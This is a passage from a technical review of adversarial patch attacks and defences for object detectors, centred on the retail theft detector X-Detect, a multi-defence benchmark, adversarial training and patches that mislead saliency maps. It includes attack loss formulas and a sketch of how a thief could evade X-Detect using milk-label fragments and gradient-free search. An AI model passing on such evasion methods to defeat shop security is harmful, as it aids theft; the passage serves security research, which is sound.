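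This could happen fairly often, because the object extraction component can raise an alert without identifying the right product. With 20 products, a component that guessed at random would disagree with the target model's "milk" 95% of the time, so the component's 98% detection rate is weak evidence that it recognised the wine. Its result on clean videos is more informative. It agreed with the target model in 70% of them, so if the target model was nearly always right there, the component named the wrong product in about three videos out of ten. There is no reason to expect it to do better when a patch covers part of the label, so perhaps a third of the correct alerts come with a picture of the wrong product. The published results include the detection rate but not how often the displayed product was correct.

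Even a wrong match may be useful to the operator. When the object extraction component causes a false alarm, it has matched the item to some other product, and a person who compares the two pictures can see the mistake. The display would help operators dismiss false alarms if they make this comparison reliably, but it would do harm if they see thirty lines drawn between two bottles and trust the computer. Hofman and colleagues chose nearest neighbours because people can easily follow how they lead to an answer, and SIFT because, in their view, its matches resemble the way people compare two pictures. They support both choices with example pictures, but neither the 2023 paper nor the journal version reports a study in which people judged alerts.

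The results do give some support to a different claim, that the component with the more understandable reasons makes detection more accurate. In the white-box test, adding the object extraction component to the scene processing component in the two-tier ensemble lowered the false positive rate from 7% to 0%, while the detection rate fell only from 89% to 88%. A second classifier that gives no reasons might have done the same, because a second check removes false alarms when the two classifiers make mistakes on different items. Hofman and colleagues did not test one.

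### Patches designed to get past X-Detect

Hofman and colleagues also computed patches with X-Detect in mind. They started from Lee and Kolter's attack, which changes the patch a little at a time:

P ← Clip( P − ε · sign( ∇_P L(P, s, t, O_c, O_b) ) )

P is the patch, ε is the step size, and L is the target model's loss for scene s under the random transformations t, given the class O_c and the box O_b. Clip keeps the colours within the printable range.

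The researchers made three versions of this attack. Against the object extraction component, they added a term that rewards matches between the patched item and a stored picture of the cheap product:

OE_SIFT = −norm( SIFT( OE(s, P), p_target ) )

A patch that lowers this term gains key points that look like those on a milk carton. The second version targeted the scene processing component by adding that component's blur, noise and other alterations to the transformations t, so that the patch had to work on the altered copies as well. The third version combined both changes.

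With X-Detect's real settings, none of these attacks converged, which means that the optimiser found no patch that fooled the target model and X-Detect together. The researchers therefore weakened the defence inside the attack. They reduced the influence of the matching term, lowered the blur from 6 to 1 and the noise from 0.35 to 0.25, and computed the patches again. Their results:

| Component the attack aims at | Patches that fooled the cart | Flagged by object extraction alone | Flagged by scene processing alone | Flagged by majority voting | Flagged by two-tier |
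|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object extraction | 99% | 100% | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Scene processing | 89% | 100% | 90% | 96% | 93% |
| Both | 53% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 90% |

Hofman and colleagues write that X-Detect detected at least 92% of these attacks, but three of the numbers in the table are 90%. They concluded in 2023 that evading X-Detect "is not possible", but wrote "improbable" in the journal version.

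The evidence is weaker than either word suggests. The two-tier ensemble flagged 88% of the patches from the white-box test, which were designed without taking account of X-Detect, and 90% to 96% of those designed to evade it. An attacker who knows the defence can always use an ordinary patch, so a well-made adaptive attack should evade detection at least as often as an ordinary one. The researchers write in the journal version that, if the defence is effective, an adaptive attack should be harder to compute and fool the target model less often, but be harder to detect, which these patches were not.

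Hofman and colleagues count the failure to converge in X-Detect's favour, but the attack itself could be the cause. One of its terms is the number of SIFT matches, a count that causes the same problem for the optimiser as the counts in the attacks on APEX and SpaNN. In the weakened version, the researchers replaced this term with a smoother one, but they trained the patches against a mild blur and tested them against a strong one.

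An attacker could avoid the problem by searching without gradients, as PatchBandit does, or by leaving part of the patch unoptimised. The object extraction component counts matching key points wherever they come from, so a photograph of a milk carton's label can supply them. A thief could surround a small adversarial pattern with pieces of that label and cover enough of the wine's own label that wine loses the vote. Hofman and colleagues do not report trying such a patch.

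## Defences compared on one benchmark, and attackers who know the defence

Hofman and colleagues tested X-Detect with their own products and patches. Most teams test their systems this way, which makes the results hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues ran 11 defences, not including X-Detect, on the same pictures and published the benchmark in October 2025. It covers only people, with no retail pictures and no altering attacks, so its results apply more directly to a street camera than to a shopping cart.

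### The same patches for every defence

The benchmark combines 13 attacks with 11 object detectors, from YOLO v2 to the transformer-based DDETR. Eight attacks supply one patch for each object detector and the other five supply six between them, for 94 patches in total. The collection is less varied than it appears, because three attacks are versions of T-SEA that differ only in how they update the patch. Pasting each patch into 1,000 photographs from INRIA and MS-COCO gave 94,000 pictures. In the main test, every person has a hiding patch, and the attacker knows the object detector's weights but not the defence.

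The table gives the AP for people, averaged over the 11 object detectors. The last column is the lowest AP for any pairing of object detector and attack.

| Defence | No patch | With patches | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 |
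| Segment and Complete | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Z-Mask | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard are almost level on average. NutNet has the best worst-case result and is among the fastest, while PAD is too slow for live video. Segment and Complete is the fastest. DIFFender may have come last partly because its published code was incomplete and Zheng and colleagues had to fill the gaps.

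An average can also hide how a defence affects a particular model. YOLO v7 resisted the patches fairly well without a defence, with an AP of 65.1. NutNet lowered this to 63.7 and DIFFender to 56.5, while NAPGuard raised it to 77.7. NutNet also lowered YOLO v7's AP by eight points on pictures without patches. NAPGuard, Ad-YOLO and Segment and Complete barely lowered AP on such pictures, presumably because they have learned what patches look like and rarely mistake part of a clean scene for one.

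The researchers also tried a creating attack, a patch that makes YOLO v2 report a person in an empty scene. Here, a higher AP means a more successful attack. AP was 35.4 without a defence, 1.0 with NAPGuard, and 0 with PAD or NutNet. With Ad-YOLO it was 35.1, because Ad-YOLO's model still labelled the patch as a person.

### Finding the patch and protecting the person

Zheng and colleagues recommend judging a defence by the AP of the attacked object, because NAPGuard was the best at locating patches but NutNet was the best at protecting people. This is weak evidence, since the average AP of the two differs by only 0.6 points. Comparing PAD with Segment and Complete gives stronger evidence. Against T-SEA patches, the IoU between the defence's mask and the real patch was similar, at 24% for PAD and 21% for Segment and Complete, but AP was 73.6 with PAD and 48.8 with Segment and Complete.

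Two opposite mistakes can give the same IoU. If a patch has 10,000 pixels, a mask that covers all of it and 40,000 pixels of shirt has an IoU of 10,000 / 50,000, or 20%. A mask that covers 2,000 pixels of the patch and nothing else also has an IoU of 20%. The first mask removes the attack and usually leaves enough of the person to recognise, while the second leaves most of the pattern in place. PAD tends to mark too much, and Segment and Complete tends to mark too little.

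### Why naturalistic patches are hard to remove

Most defences did little against naturalistic patches. AP under the diffusion patches of Lin, Chu and colleagues was 71.2 without a defence, 71.4 with Segment and Complete, 74.0 with NAPGuard and 84.6 with PAD, the best of the six defences compared.

But the diffusion patches also do less damage than T-SEA patches when there is no defence. T-SEA patches left an AP of only 36.6 in that case. Even with NutNet running, AP was 68.0 under T-SEA and 81.3 under the diffusion patches, so an attacker trying to avoid detection still does better with T-SEA's garish pattern. The diffusion patches worked better only against NAPGuard, although its developers designed it for naturalistic patches.

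Zheng and colleagues found little difference between the frequencies in garish and naturalistic patches. This counts against the usual explanation, that a patch's effect lies in its high frequencies (the fine detail) and that the fine detail of a naturalistic patch resembles its surroundings. They then used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from two sets of pictures. An FID of 0 means that the statistics match. Among patches computed on Faster R-CNN, the FID was 57 to 75 between the three garish kinds, and 149 to 173 between the garish kinds and the two naturalistic kinds. A defence trained on garish patches therefore has no training examples that resemble a naturalistic patch such as a printed dog.

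An exception in their supplement supports this. One garish clothing pattern, computed on YOLO v2, was also far from the other garish patches, and it got past NAPGuard, leaving an AP of 47.5 against 72.9 for T-SEA. The pattern doesn't look like an ordinary picture, so unfamiliarity is the likelier cause. But the distances don't explain why NutNet, which was trained only on clean pictures, gains less against the naturalistic patches for Faster R-CNN, since those were also further from clean photographs than the garish ones were.

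If unfamiliarity is the problem, more varied training should help. The researchers retrained Segment and Complete, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on 60% of the benchmark's pictures and tested them on seven attacks. AP rose by an average of 15.09 points over the 21 pairs of defence and attack. The median gain was 8 points. The average was higher partly because Segment and Complete gained 67 points against AdvCloak, a patch for clothing, rising from 4.2 to 71.3.

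Five of the seven attacks also appeared in the training pictures, probably with the same patches. The 94 patches cannot be split at exactly 60%, so each patch's pictures must have been divided between training and testing. The other two, AdvCloak and a T-shirt attack, are therefore the fairer test. The average gain on these two was 29 points, although Ad-YOLO still reached only 22 against AdvCloak. Variety in the training patches matters more than realism here. Retraining NAPGuard on the printed patches of APRICOT lowered its AP against AdvCloak from 52 to 44.

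### Printed patches

For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with an iPhone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five light levels and at angles up to 90 degrees to either side. The patches weakened with distance, and AP rose from about 60 at close range to 85 at 9 metres. Defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defences. With only 18 frames per patch, few patches can have appeared in every combination of distance, light and angle, so these results show trends rather than precise rates.

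Most defences that did well on digital images also did well on real footage. PAD was the exception. It still found the printed patches, but it also marked whole people as patches and removed them, so the object detector missed them. The researchers don't explain why this happened mainly with real footage. One plausible cause is that PAD looks for areas whose image quality differs from the rest of the picture. A pasted patch has a different compression history from the photograph around it, but a camera records a printed patch and its wearer together, so that clue is missing. PAD then has to rely more on whether an area fits its surroundings, and a person standing in front of a wall may not.

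### Certified defences with one, two and three patches

Zheng and colleagues also compared the two certified defences with the others on T-SEA patches. These are the results for YOLO v3:

| AP for people | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.2 | 29.8 | 27.1 |
| ObjectSeeker (certified) | 69.2 | 68.9 | – |
| DetectorGuard (certified) | 68.5 | 68.3 | – |
| Segment and Complete | 61.9 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
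| PAD | 86.6 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| NAPGuard | 87.4 | 85.2 | 83.1 |
| NutNet | 87.4 | 84.0 | 82.1 |

The certified systems lost almost nothing when a second patch was added, but they started about 18 points behind the best uncertified ones. The table has no three-patch figures for them. For ObjectSeeker, this is presumably because three patches would require too many combinations of masks. DetectorGuard's score may be too low, because it responds to a hidden person by raising an alert, which adds no box.

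The comparison favours the uncertified defences because the attacker did not take them into account. A patch designed against NutNet could lower NutNet's score, whereas a certificate holds whatever the pattern. Other figures for a certified system can still depend on the pattern. When Byrd Victorica and colleagues used ObjectSeeker to raise alerts, the share of patches it caught depended on how well the patches worked, because a patch that hides nobody leaves no difference between the masked and unmasked pictures.

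### Attackers who know the defence

Zheng and colleagues tested Segment and Complete, Z-Mask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet with the adaptive attacks their developers had used. For Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, they added the defence's output to the attacker's loss, and for Local Gradients Smoothing they rewarded smooth patches. PAD depends on the segmentation network SAM, whose gradients they considered untraceable, so they only required the patch to match its surroundings in content and image quality.

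Attackers who knew the defence easily defeated Segment and Complete. They also easily defeated Local Gradients Smoothing, because a patch can be smooth and still work. PAD was largely unaffected, Z-Mask and Jedi also held up, and DIFFender held up better than NutNet. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to the complexity of SAM and DIFFender's to the randomness of its diffusion model, both of which make the attack hard to optimise. Z-Mask looks for unusually strong activations and Jedi for high entropy, and Zheng and colleagues argue that a patch without these properties loses its effect.

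If the argument for Z-Mask and Jedi is correct, attackers face a real obstacle, because hiding the attack weakens it. But both defences were already weak, with a mean AP below 60, so their AP had less room to fall. The explanations for PAD and DIFFender concern the attacker's method. A patch that gets past these two defences may well exist, and the optimiser may not have found it.

### Whether a hidden gradient counts as robustness

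In 2018, Athalye and colleagues showed that many defences seemed robust only because they kept the attacker from getting useful gradients. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) summarises the three cases they identified and the remedies. A hard threshold has no useful gradient ("shattered"), a random step gives a different gradient each time ("stochastic"), and a long chain of calculations can make the gradient vanish or explode.

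If a defence uses a threshold, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient through a smooth approximation of it. The simplest approximation, the straight-through estimator, treats the defence's output as equal to its input. This is nearly true if the defence blacks out a few suspicious pixels and passes on the rest, so the gradient from the object detector still shows which way to change the patch. If a defence includes a random step, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, much as expectation over transformations averages over camera views. If a defence involves a long chain of calculations, the attacker rewrites them in an equivalent form that is easier to optimise.

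A better attack can greatly lower a defence's measured accuracy, as happened with DiffPure, which protects image classifiers by adding noise to a picture and letting a diffusion model remove it. In its original evaluation, 70.64% of attacked pictures still got the right label, but the attack used only an approximate gradient, because the exact one seemed to require keeping every denoising step in memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, store only the intermediate pictures and the noise, and recalculate each step when the gradient reaches it. With exact gradients, the figure fell to 42.75%, judged over 50 random runs per picture. Accuracy on unattacked pictures was 93%.

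*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a lower figure of 16.8%, from a test that removed the randomness. A deployed DiffPure would keep the randomness, so 43% is probably closer to the protection it offers. About 28 of the original 71 points were due to weak attacks, and the other 43 held up against a much stronger one. These experiments used faint noise over the whole image rather than patches, but DIFFender also gets its resistance partly from a random diffusion process.

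No one has run a comparable test on PAD. SAM is a neural network, and an attacker could try the straight-through estimator on the steps around it that have no gradient. Until someone does, PAD's result may reflect a weak attack. The same doubt applies to the SIFT matching in X-Detect.

Hiding the gradient still gives a shop some protection, because few thieves could carry out such an attack. But it protects less than it seems to, because a skilled person needs to compute the patch only once, and then anyone can print it.

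### One set of clothes against nine defences

The attacker may not need the defence's gradients. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, computed a pattern for a shirt and trousers using three versions of Faster R-CNN together. One was undefended, one was trained on attacked images, and one used Feature Norm Clipping, which caps unusually strong activations. Two people wore the printed clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The researchers counted a frame as a successful attack if the model drew no sufficiently accurate "person" box with a confidence above 0.5.

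The clothes succeeded in 96% of frames whether there was no defence, Segment and Complete, or NAPGuard. The rate was 88% with Jedi and 83% with Local Gradients Smoothing. The team computed the pattern without using any of these four defences. The rate was lowest, at 65%, for the model trained on attacked pictures. For each of the team's four sets of clothes, the rates with Segment and Complete and with NAPGuard were exactly the same as without a defence, presumably because neither recognised the pattern as a patch.

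The effectiveness of a defence also depends on patch size. In a digital test with patches designed against Feature Norm Clipping, the defence kept AP above 53 when the patch's edge was a fifth of the diagonal of the person's box, but no longer helped when the edge was 1.5 times that length. A defence can also make it harder to detect people in ordinary patterned clothing. When rendered clothes had a random pattern, AP was 88.5 for the undefended model but 48.5 with Segment and Complete.

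### Hardening the object detector

A model's owner can also train the object detector itself to withstand patches. In adversarial training, the attacker's loop runs inside the ordinary training loop:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

The inner part searches for the change δ to picture x that most increases the loss L, given the correct boxes and labels y. The outer part adjusts the model's weights θ to lower the loss on the changed pictures. No separate component stands between the patch and the model, so an attacker can use the ordinary attack loop with exact gradients, and the measured robustness is therefore more trustworthy than that of a defence with hidden gradients.

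*PBCAT* presents a version of adversarial training for object detectors. During training, each object has a 50% chance of getting a square patch at a random position in its box, because the model could use a patch at a fixed position to guess where the box is. The method divides the square into 64 parts and selects the half where the loss is most sensitive to changes. It changes pixel values by up to 64 on a 255-point scale in those parts, and by up to 4 across the whole image. It uses each gradient calculation both to update the model's weights and to compute the next attack. Training a Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for an earlier method that used only faint noise.

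The next table gives AP for people with Faster R-CNN, against attackers who knew the defence:

| Defence | No patch | Patch of Thys and colleagues | Clothes, repeating pattern | Clothes, camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Segment and Complete | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Training with faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
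| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT's training did not include adversarial clothes. The faint noise in its training seems to be essential for resisting them, because training with patches alone gave an AP of only 1.6 against the repeating pattern and did not help even against ordinary patches. Larger training patches gave worse results, perhaps because they covered too much of the object.

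PBCAT's gains are smaller when the detector has to find more than people. Over all 80 classes in MS-COCO, which is the more relevant test for a shop, detectors attacked with small patches had an AP of 18.4 after ordinary training and 37.8 after PBCAT. The evaluation left out YOLO models because PBCAT needs a starting network that has already had adversarial training, and none was available for YOLO.

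*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with a filter that blurs areas of strong contrast. An attacker can evade the filter by keeping every pixel between about 0.42 and 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. This low-contrast patch was the strongest of three adaptive attacks on the filter alone, reducing AP to 58.8. When the model also had adversarial training against faint changes, AP was 92.7 under the same attack and at least 88.0 under all three. The combination scored 70.1 against the repeating pattern and 54.6 against camouflage. The tests closely resemble those in *PBCAT*, so the combination probably does better than PBCAT against the repeating pattern and about as well against camouflage.

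An attacker can compute a new patch on the hardened model. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tested this with YOLO v10. They computed a patch, trained the model on pictures containing it, computed a "second-order" patch on the hardened model, and repeated the process for several rounds. The model's AP, averaged over IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95, was 59 on clean pictures and 52 with plain grey squares on half the people. In the simplest version, with one new patch per round and no older ones in training, the patches lowered AP by a further 10 points on average and by up to 16.

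Training on three new patches per round helped, but a model trained only on the latest patches became weaker against older ones. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set fixed this. Later patches still lowered AP below the level with grey squares, and Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. Their method is simpler than PBCAT because it pastes in a few finished patches, whereas PBCAT computes a new change at every step. The result therefore doesn't show that PBCAT would fail in the same way.

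Hardening one model may also lead to patches that do more damage to other models. The researchers tested their patches on 21 ordinary YOLO models. When the defender had kept the older patches in training, later patches tended to damage these models more than the first ones did, though not in every round. Each round also takes the defender much more computation than the attacker. The attacker needs about three and a half hours on one consumer graphics card to compute a patch, while the defender has to retrain the model for 100 passes through the 118,000 training pictures of MS-COCO.

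## Patches that also mislead the explanation

An attacker who expects a person or a program to check a saliency map can design the patch to mislead the map too. Grad-CAM usually shows a hot spot on an ordinary patch, and SentiNet relies on this to detect attacks. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) presents patches that change a classifier's label without producing the hot spot.

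### A second term in the loss

Their attack is the usual optimisation loop with one more term. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the patch that minimises

−ln P(t | x̃) + λ · Σ_ij m(i, j) · Ĝ_t(i, j)

Here x̃ is the patched image, and P(t | x̃) is the classifier's probability for t, the attacker's target label. Ĝ_t is the Grad-CAM map for that label, scaled to sum to 1, and m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The sum is therefore the share of the map's total that falls on the patch. The weight λ was 0.05 in the main test.

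Suppose one patch gives "milk" a probability of 0.90 and has 76% of the heatmap's heat on it. Its loss is −ln(0.90) + 0.05 × 0.76 = 0.143. Another patch gives "milk" a probability of only 0.88 but has 7% of the heat, so its loss is −ln(0.88) + 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.131. Minimising the loss therefore favours the second patch, which produces slightly lower confidence but draws much less of the heat.

Subramanya and colleagues pasted a 64-by-64-pixel patch into a corner of each picture, away from the main object. They computed a new patch for each picture and chose the target label at random from the wrong classes. The patch covers 8.2% of the picture, so an even heatmap would have 8.2% of its heat there.

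| Classifier | Ordinary patch: wanted label | Ordinary patch: heat on patch | Hiding term added: wanted label | Hiding term added: heat on patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, ImageNet | 99.98% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 100% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |
| GAIN, PASCAL VOC | 94.3% | 37.9% | 94.7% | 3.2% |

GAIN is a classifier trained on outlines of objects to make its Grad-CAM maps more accurate. It was the only one of the four classifiers on which hiding the patch from the explanation did not make the attack less successful. With the hiding patch, VGG19 kept the original label for 3% of the pictures and gave another 19% a label that was neither the original nor the attacker's target.

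An unusually cold corner might reveal the patch, so the researchers tried a version that also encourages heat in the opposite corner. The heat map became more even, with 15% of the heat on the patch, and the attacker's chosen label still appeared in 83.5% of the pictures.

They also computed universal patches for GAIN, one for each of the 20 VOC classes, and tested them on new pictures. With the hiding term, no patch had more than 3.7% of the Grad-CAM heat. The wanted label appeared in at least 84% of pictures for 19 of the classes, and in 34% for "cow". Grad-CAM can evidently also miss control patches made without this term. The one for "bus" worked in 93% of pictures and had none of the heat, and the one for "plant" worked in 99% and had 1%.

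### Why the map is wrong

Patch attacks make it easier to check whether an explanation is faithful. The attacker changed nothing outside the patch, so the patch must have caused the new label, and a map that leaves it out is unfaithful. In other cases, faithfulness is usually hard to judge because nobody knows what really caused the output.

The way Grad-CAM works suggests how this can happen. It calculates a heat value for each cell in a late layer, then stretches the grid over the picture as if each cell stood for the pixels beneath it. But a cell in a deep layer also responds to distant pixels, so a patch in one corner can create evidence for "milk" in cells elsewhere. The map may then correctly highlight those cells but place the heat over the wrong pixels. Noppel and Wressnegger describe the general weakness in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of review common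 in security research). Methods that explain a finished model use a separate calculation, which can diverge from the model's own, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

The area Grad-CAM highlights may have contributed to the wrong prediction even if it lies outside the patch, especially if the patch was computed for one picture. For example, if a patch makes a model classify a bulldog as a soccer ball, the dog's round head may have helped. But such a highlight is not much help to someone who needs to find and remove the patch.

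Explanation methods that cover parts of the picture seem harder to deceive. Subramanya and colleagues tested their GAIN patches with Occluding Patch, which slides a small black box over the picture and records how far the score falls. The share of heat on the patch dropped from 80% to 32%, a large drop given that the patches were optimised only against Grad-CAM. But 32% is still almost four times the patch's share of the picture's area, so the patch probably remained visible on many of these maps.

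This suggests using several explanation methods at once. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes averaging the maps from different methods as a simple defence, since an attacker who targets one method leaves the others mostly intact. Averaging the two GAIN results above would put about 17% of the heat on the patch, twice its share of the area. An attacker who knows which methods the defender averages could add all of them to the loss.

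Most attacks on image explanations in the survey alter the input to change the explanation map but not the label. They are less useful to a thief, who wants to change the label without changing the map.

### Joint attacks on the whole picture

Other researchers have attacked the label and the explanation map together with faint changes to every pixel. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) presents ADV², an attack that looks for the smallest change that produces both a chosen wrong label and a chosen map. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) describes a version that only needs to query the model, and reports maps that are hard to tell from those of the unaltered pictures.

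Both methods compute a new change for each picture. In *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024) instead trained a generator to make one faint pattern that works on most pictures. The generator's loss is the usual loss on the label plus the distance between the explanation maps before and after the change. Once the label is wrong by a set margin, the optimiser reduces only the distance between the maps.

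Ning and colleagues call changing the label and preserving the map contradictory aims, but pursuing both did not weaken the label attack. On ImageNet with DenseNet-121, the pattern changed the label of 77.5% of pictures, compared with 77.0% for a similar attack that ignored the map. The map was preserved only slightly better. With Grad-CAM, the IoU between the hot areas before and after the change was 0.51, compared with 0.46 for the attack that ignored the map. Ning and colleagues describe the maps as "perceptually indistinguishable" from the clean ones, which is hard to reconcile with an IoU of 0.51. The improvement was larger with RTS, a network trained to draw such maps, where the IoU rose from 0.60 to 0.74.

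Attacks that slightly change the whole picture are of little use to a shopper. They are also a weaker test of whether an explanation is faithful, because the highlighted area may well be part of the true cause of the prediction, as Subramanya and colleagues point out about their own test of this kind.

### Object detectors and printed patches

The closest test on an object detector is in *We Can Always Catch You* (Liang, Li and Huang, 2021), which made Grad-CAM maps for the class "person" on pictures where a patch from Thys and colleagues hid someone from YOLO. To Liang and colleagues' surprise, the maps highlighted the patch, even though it hid the person. This can happen because Thys and colleagues' loss lowers only the objectness score, so the patch can still raise the "person" score. Liang and colleagues speculate that the model treats the patch as extra people in front of the real one.

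As a defence, the researchers painted the hottest 15% of pixels grey and ran YOLO again. Only 4 of 50 patches still hid the person. They then adjusted the same patches to lower their heat. At each step, they changed a pixel only if the change would not make the person easier to detect, or if its effect on the heat was at least three times its effect on detection. They stopped once the patch's total heat had fallen by about 70%. With these adjusted patches, 28 of the 50 still hid the person after the hottest pixels were painted grey.

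One adjusted patch worked digitally but failed when printed, apparently because the adjustment had added fine texture that the printer or camera lost. The researchers then blurred and darkened the patch during optimization to imitate printing, and the new version worked in front of a camera. They show this in example photographs and give no success rate for printed patches.

The second defence works without a heat map. It starts with a small part of the picture and adds more of it step by step, raising an alert if a person found in a smaller part disappears from a larger one. It caught 48 of the 50 original patches and 47 of the 50 adjusted ones. It raised no false alarms on 100 clean pictures, but that is too few to rule out a false positive rate of 3%. The attacker in this test had prepared for the heat map but not for the new check.

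In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) use the map to help an attack carry over to other models. They compute a paint pattern for a car with a loss that breaks up the hot area on the vehicle and spreads the heat over the scene. Because different networks tend to attend to the same parts of a car, they expect a pattern that disperses the heat to work on other models too, and they tested it on classifiers and object detectors. The loss uses the map for the car's true class, so a map for the wrong label could still highlight the paint.

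Nobody appears to have tested the attack that matters most at a checkout, in which a printed patch makes an object detector label wine as "milk" and the heatmap for "milk" does not highlight the patch.

### Does hiding from the map weaken the patch?

A patch works only by influencing the output, so the loss term for fooling the model should conflict with the term for hiding the patch from the explanation. *Jujutsu* (2021) reports a test in which they conflicted very strongly.

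Jujutsu is a defence for image classifiers. Much like SentiNet, it copies the most salient area of a picture to an unimportant part of another picture and checks whether the second picture then gets the same label. In the paper's own comparison on ImageNet, Jujutsu detected 97% of the attacks and SentiNet 73%. The paper also tested an adaptive attack with an added term that pushes the patch's saliency towards zero, and attack success fell from 99% to 4.9% on average.

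Subramanya and colleagues' attacker lost at most 22 percentage points in their main tests, so the conflict can't always be so severe. The difference may be partly due to the maps. Jujutsu calculates how sensitive the output is to each pixel, averaged over several samples, while Grad-CAM works on a coarse grid, where heat can move to a neighbouring cell without the patch losing its effect. The attack on Jujutsu may also have been too weak. It had to find one patch for many pictures, and the calculation was so slow that one patch took about 18 days, even after the researchers limited training to 200 pictures and cut the samples per map from 50 to 5.

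Liang and colleagues' result lies in between, since the filter stopped 22 of the 50 adjusted patches. Penalising strong activations also weakened Rossolini and colleagues' patches, and the adaptive tests of SpaNN gave similar results. A program that uses a saliency map thus probably makes the attacker's work harder, by an amount that depends on the map and the attacker's effort.

### Stored pictures fail in other ways

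X-Detect's matching component compares key points without using the target model's weights or gradients, so adding a loss term that targets the model's heat map does not affect it. It can still make mistakes when a sticker is made from a real milk label or when the shop has not photographed a new bottle design.

If a thief completely deceives X-Detect's matching, the component also labels the bottle as milk, like the target model, and no guard sees an explanation. A heat map, by contrast, may accompany an alert that something else triggered. If the patch has moved the heat to the bottle's neck, the guard gets a correct alert with a misleading picture and may dismiss the alert. A partial deception is easier to spot with matched pictures, because the lines would run from the sticker to a milk carton.

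Explanations by example do not always have these advantages, which come from the key points. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a review of explanations in computer security, describes an experiment on a system that uses a neural network to pick the training pictures most similar to a new one. Small changes to the new picture replaced all three of the top examples without changing its label. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) cites similar attacks on classifiers that justify a label by comparing the picture with learned prototypes. A shop that replaced the key points with a neural network's features, perhaps to handle more products, would give the attacker a gradient to follow.

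### What explanations tell an attacker

Explanations can also help attackers directly. Nadeem and colleagues list attackers as one of three groups who use explanations, along with people who build models and people who work with them. In one of their examples, attackers used an explanation method to find the few bytes they had to change in a malicious program's header to get it past a detector. Similarly, *Object Hider* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM to object detectors and uses the heat map to decide where to put patches that hide objects from the detector.

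An attacker with the model's weights can compute explanation maps directly. To an attacker without the weights, explanations are more useful for copying the model. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy models or recover private data. In one, copying a handwritten-digit classifier to 95% accuracy took 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels. For larger image classifiers, gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold. In another, training the copy on explanations as well as predictions improved its accuracy by 1 to 9 percentage points, depending on the images.

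A more accurate copy of the detector should help an attacker make a more effective patch, as the work on shadow models by Na and colleagues suggests. But the tenfold saving requires raw gradients, which a shop would have no reason to show anyone. A blurry heat map or a pair of matched photographs reveals much less. The image models in the review are also classifiers rather than object detectors.

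X-Detect's displays would give a thief practical help in improving a patch. If the labels on the altered copies showed that the patch failed only on the blurred and noisy ones, the thief would know to train the next patch against blur and noise. The thief could also treat the number of matching lines as a score and try to improve it one sticker at a time, using a search that needs no gradients.

A shop could therefore show the reasons only to staff and ask the customer to scan the barcode. This removes the easiest way for attackers to obtain explanations, but Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways, including reports leaked after a legitimate user receives them and maps that attackers reconstruct from the model's predictions alone. They conclude that no defence works equally well against all five. Hofman and colleagues have also published the strengths of the blur and noise that X-Detect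 uses, though a shop can at least change those settings.

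## Whether explanations help people judge an alert

Even if a shop shows the reasons for an alert only to its staff, those reasons are useful only if they help staff make better decisions. Hofman and colleagues expect that they will, and want patch detectors for retail to explain their alerts so that a chain does not falsely accuse a customer of theft. They add that a wrongly accused customer is unlikely to return and that the company's reputation suffers. They do not report testing with people whether explanations improve these decisions.

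### False accusations in shops

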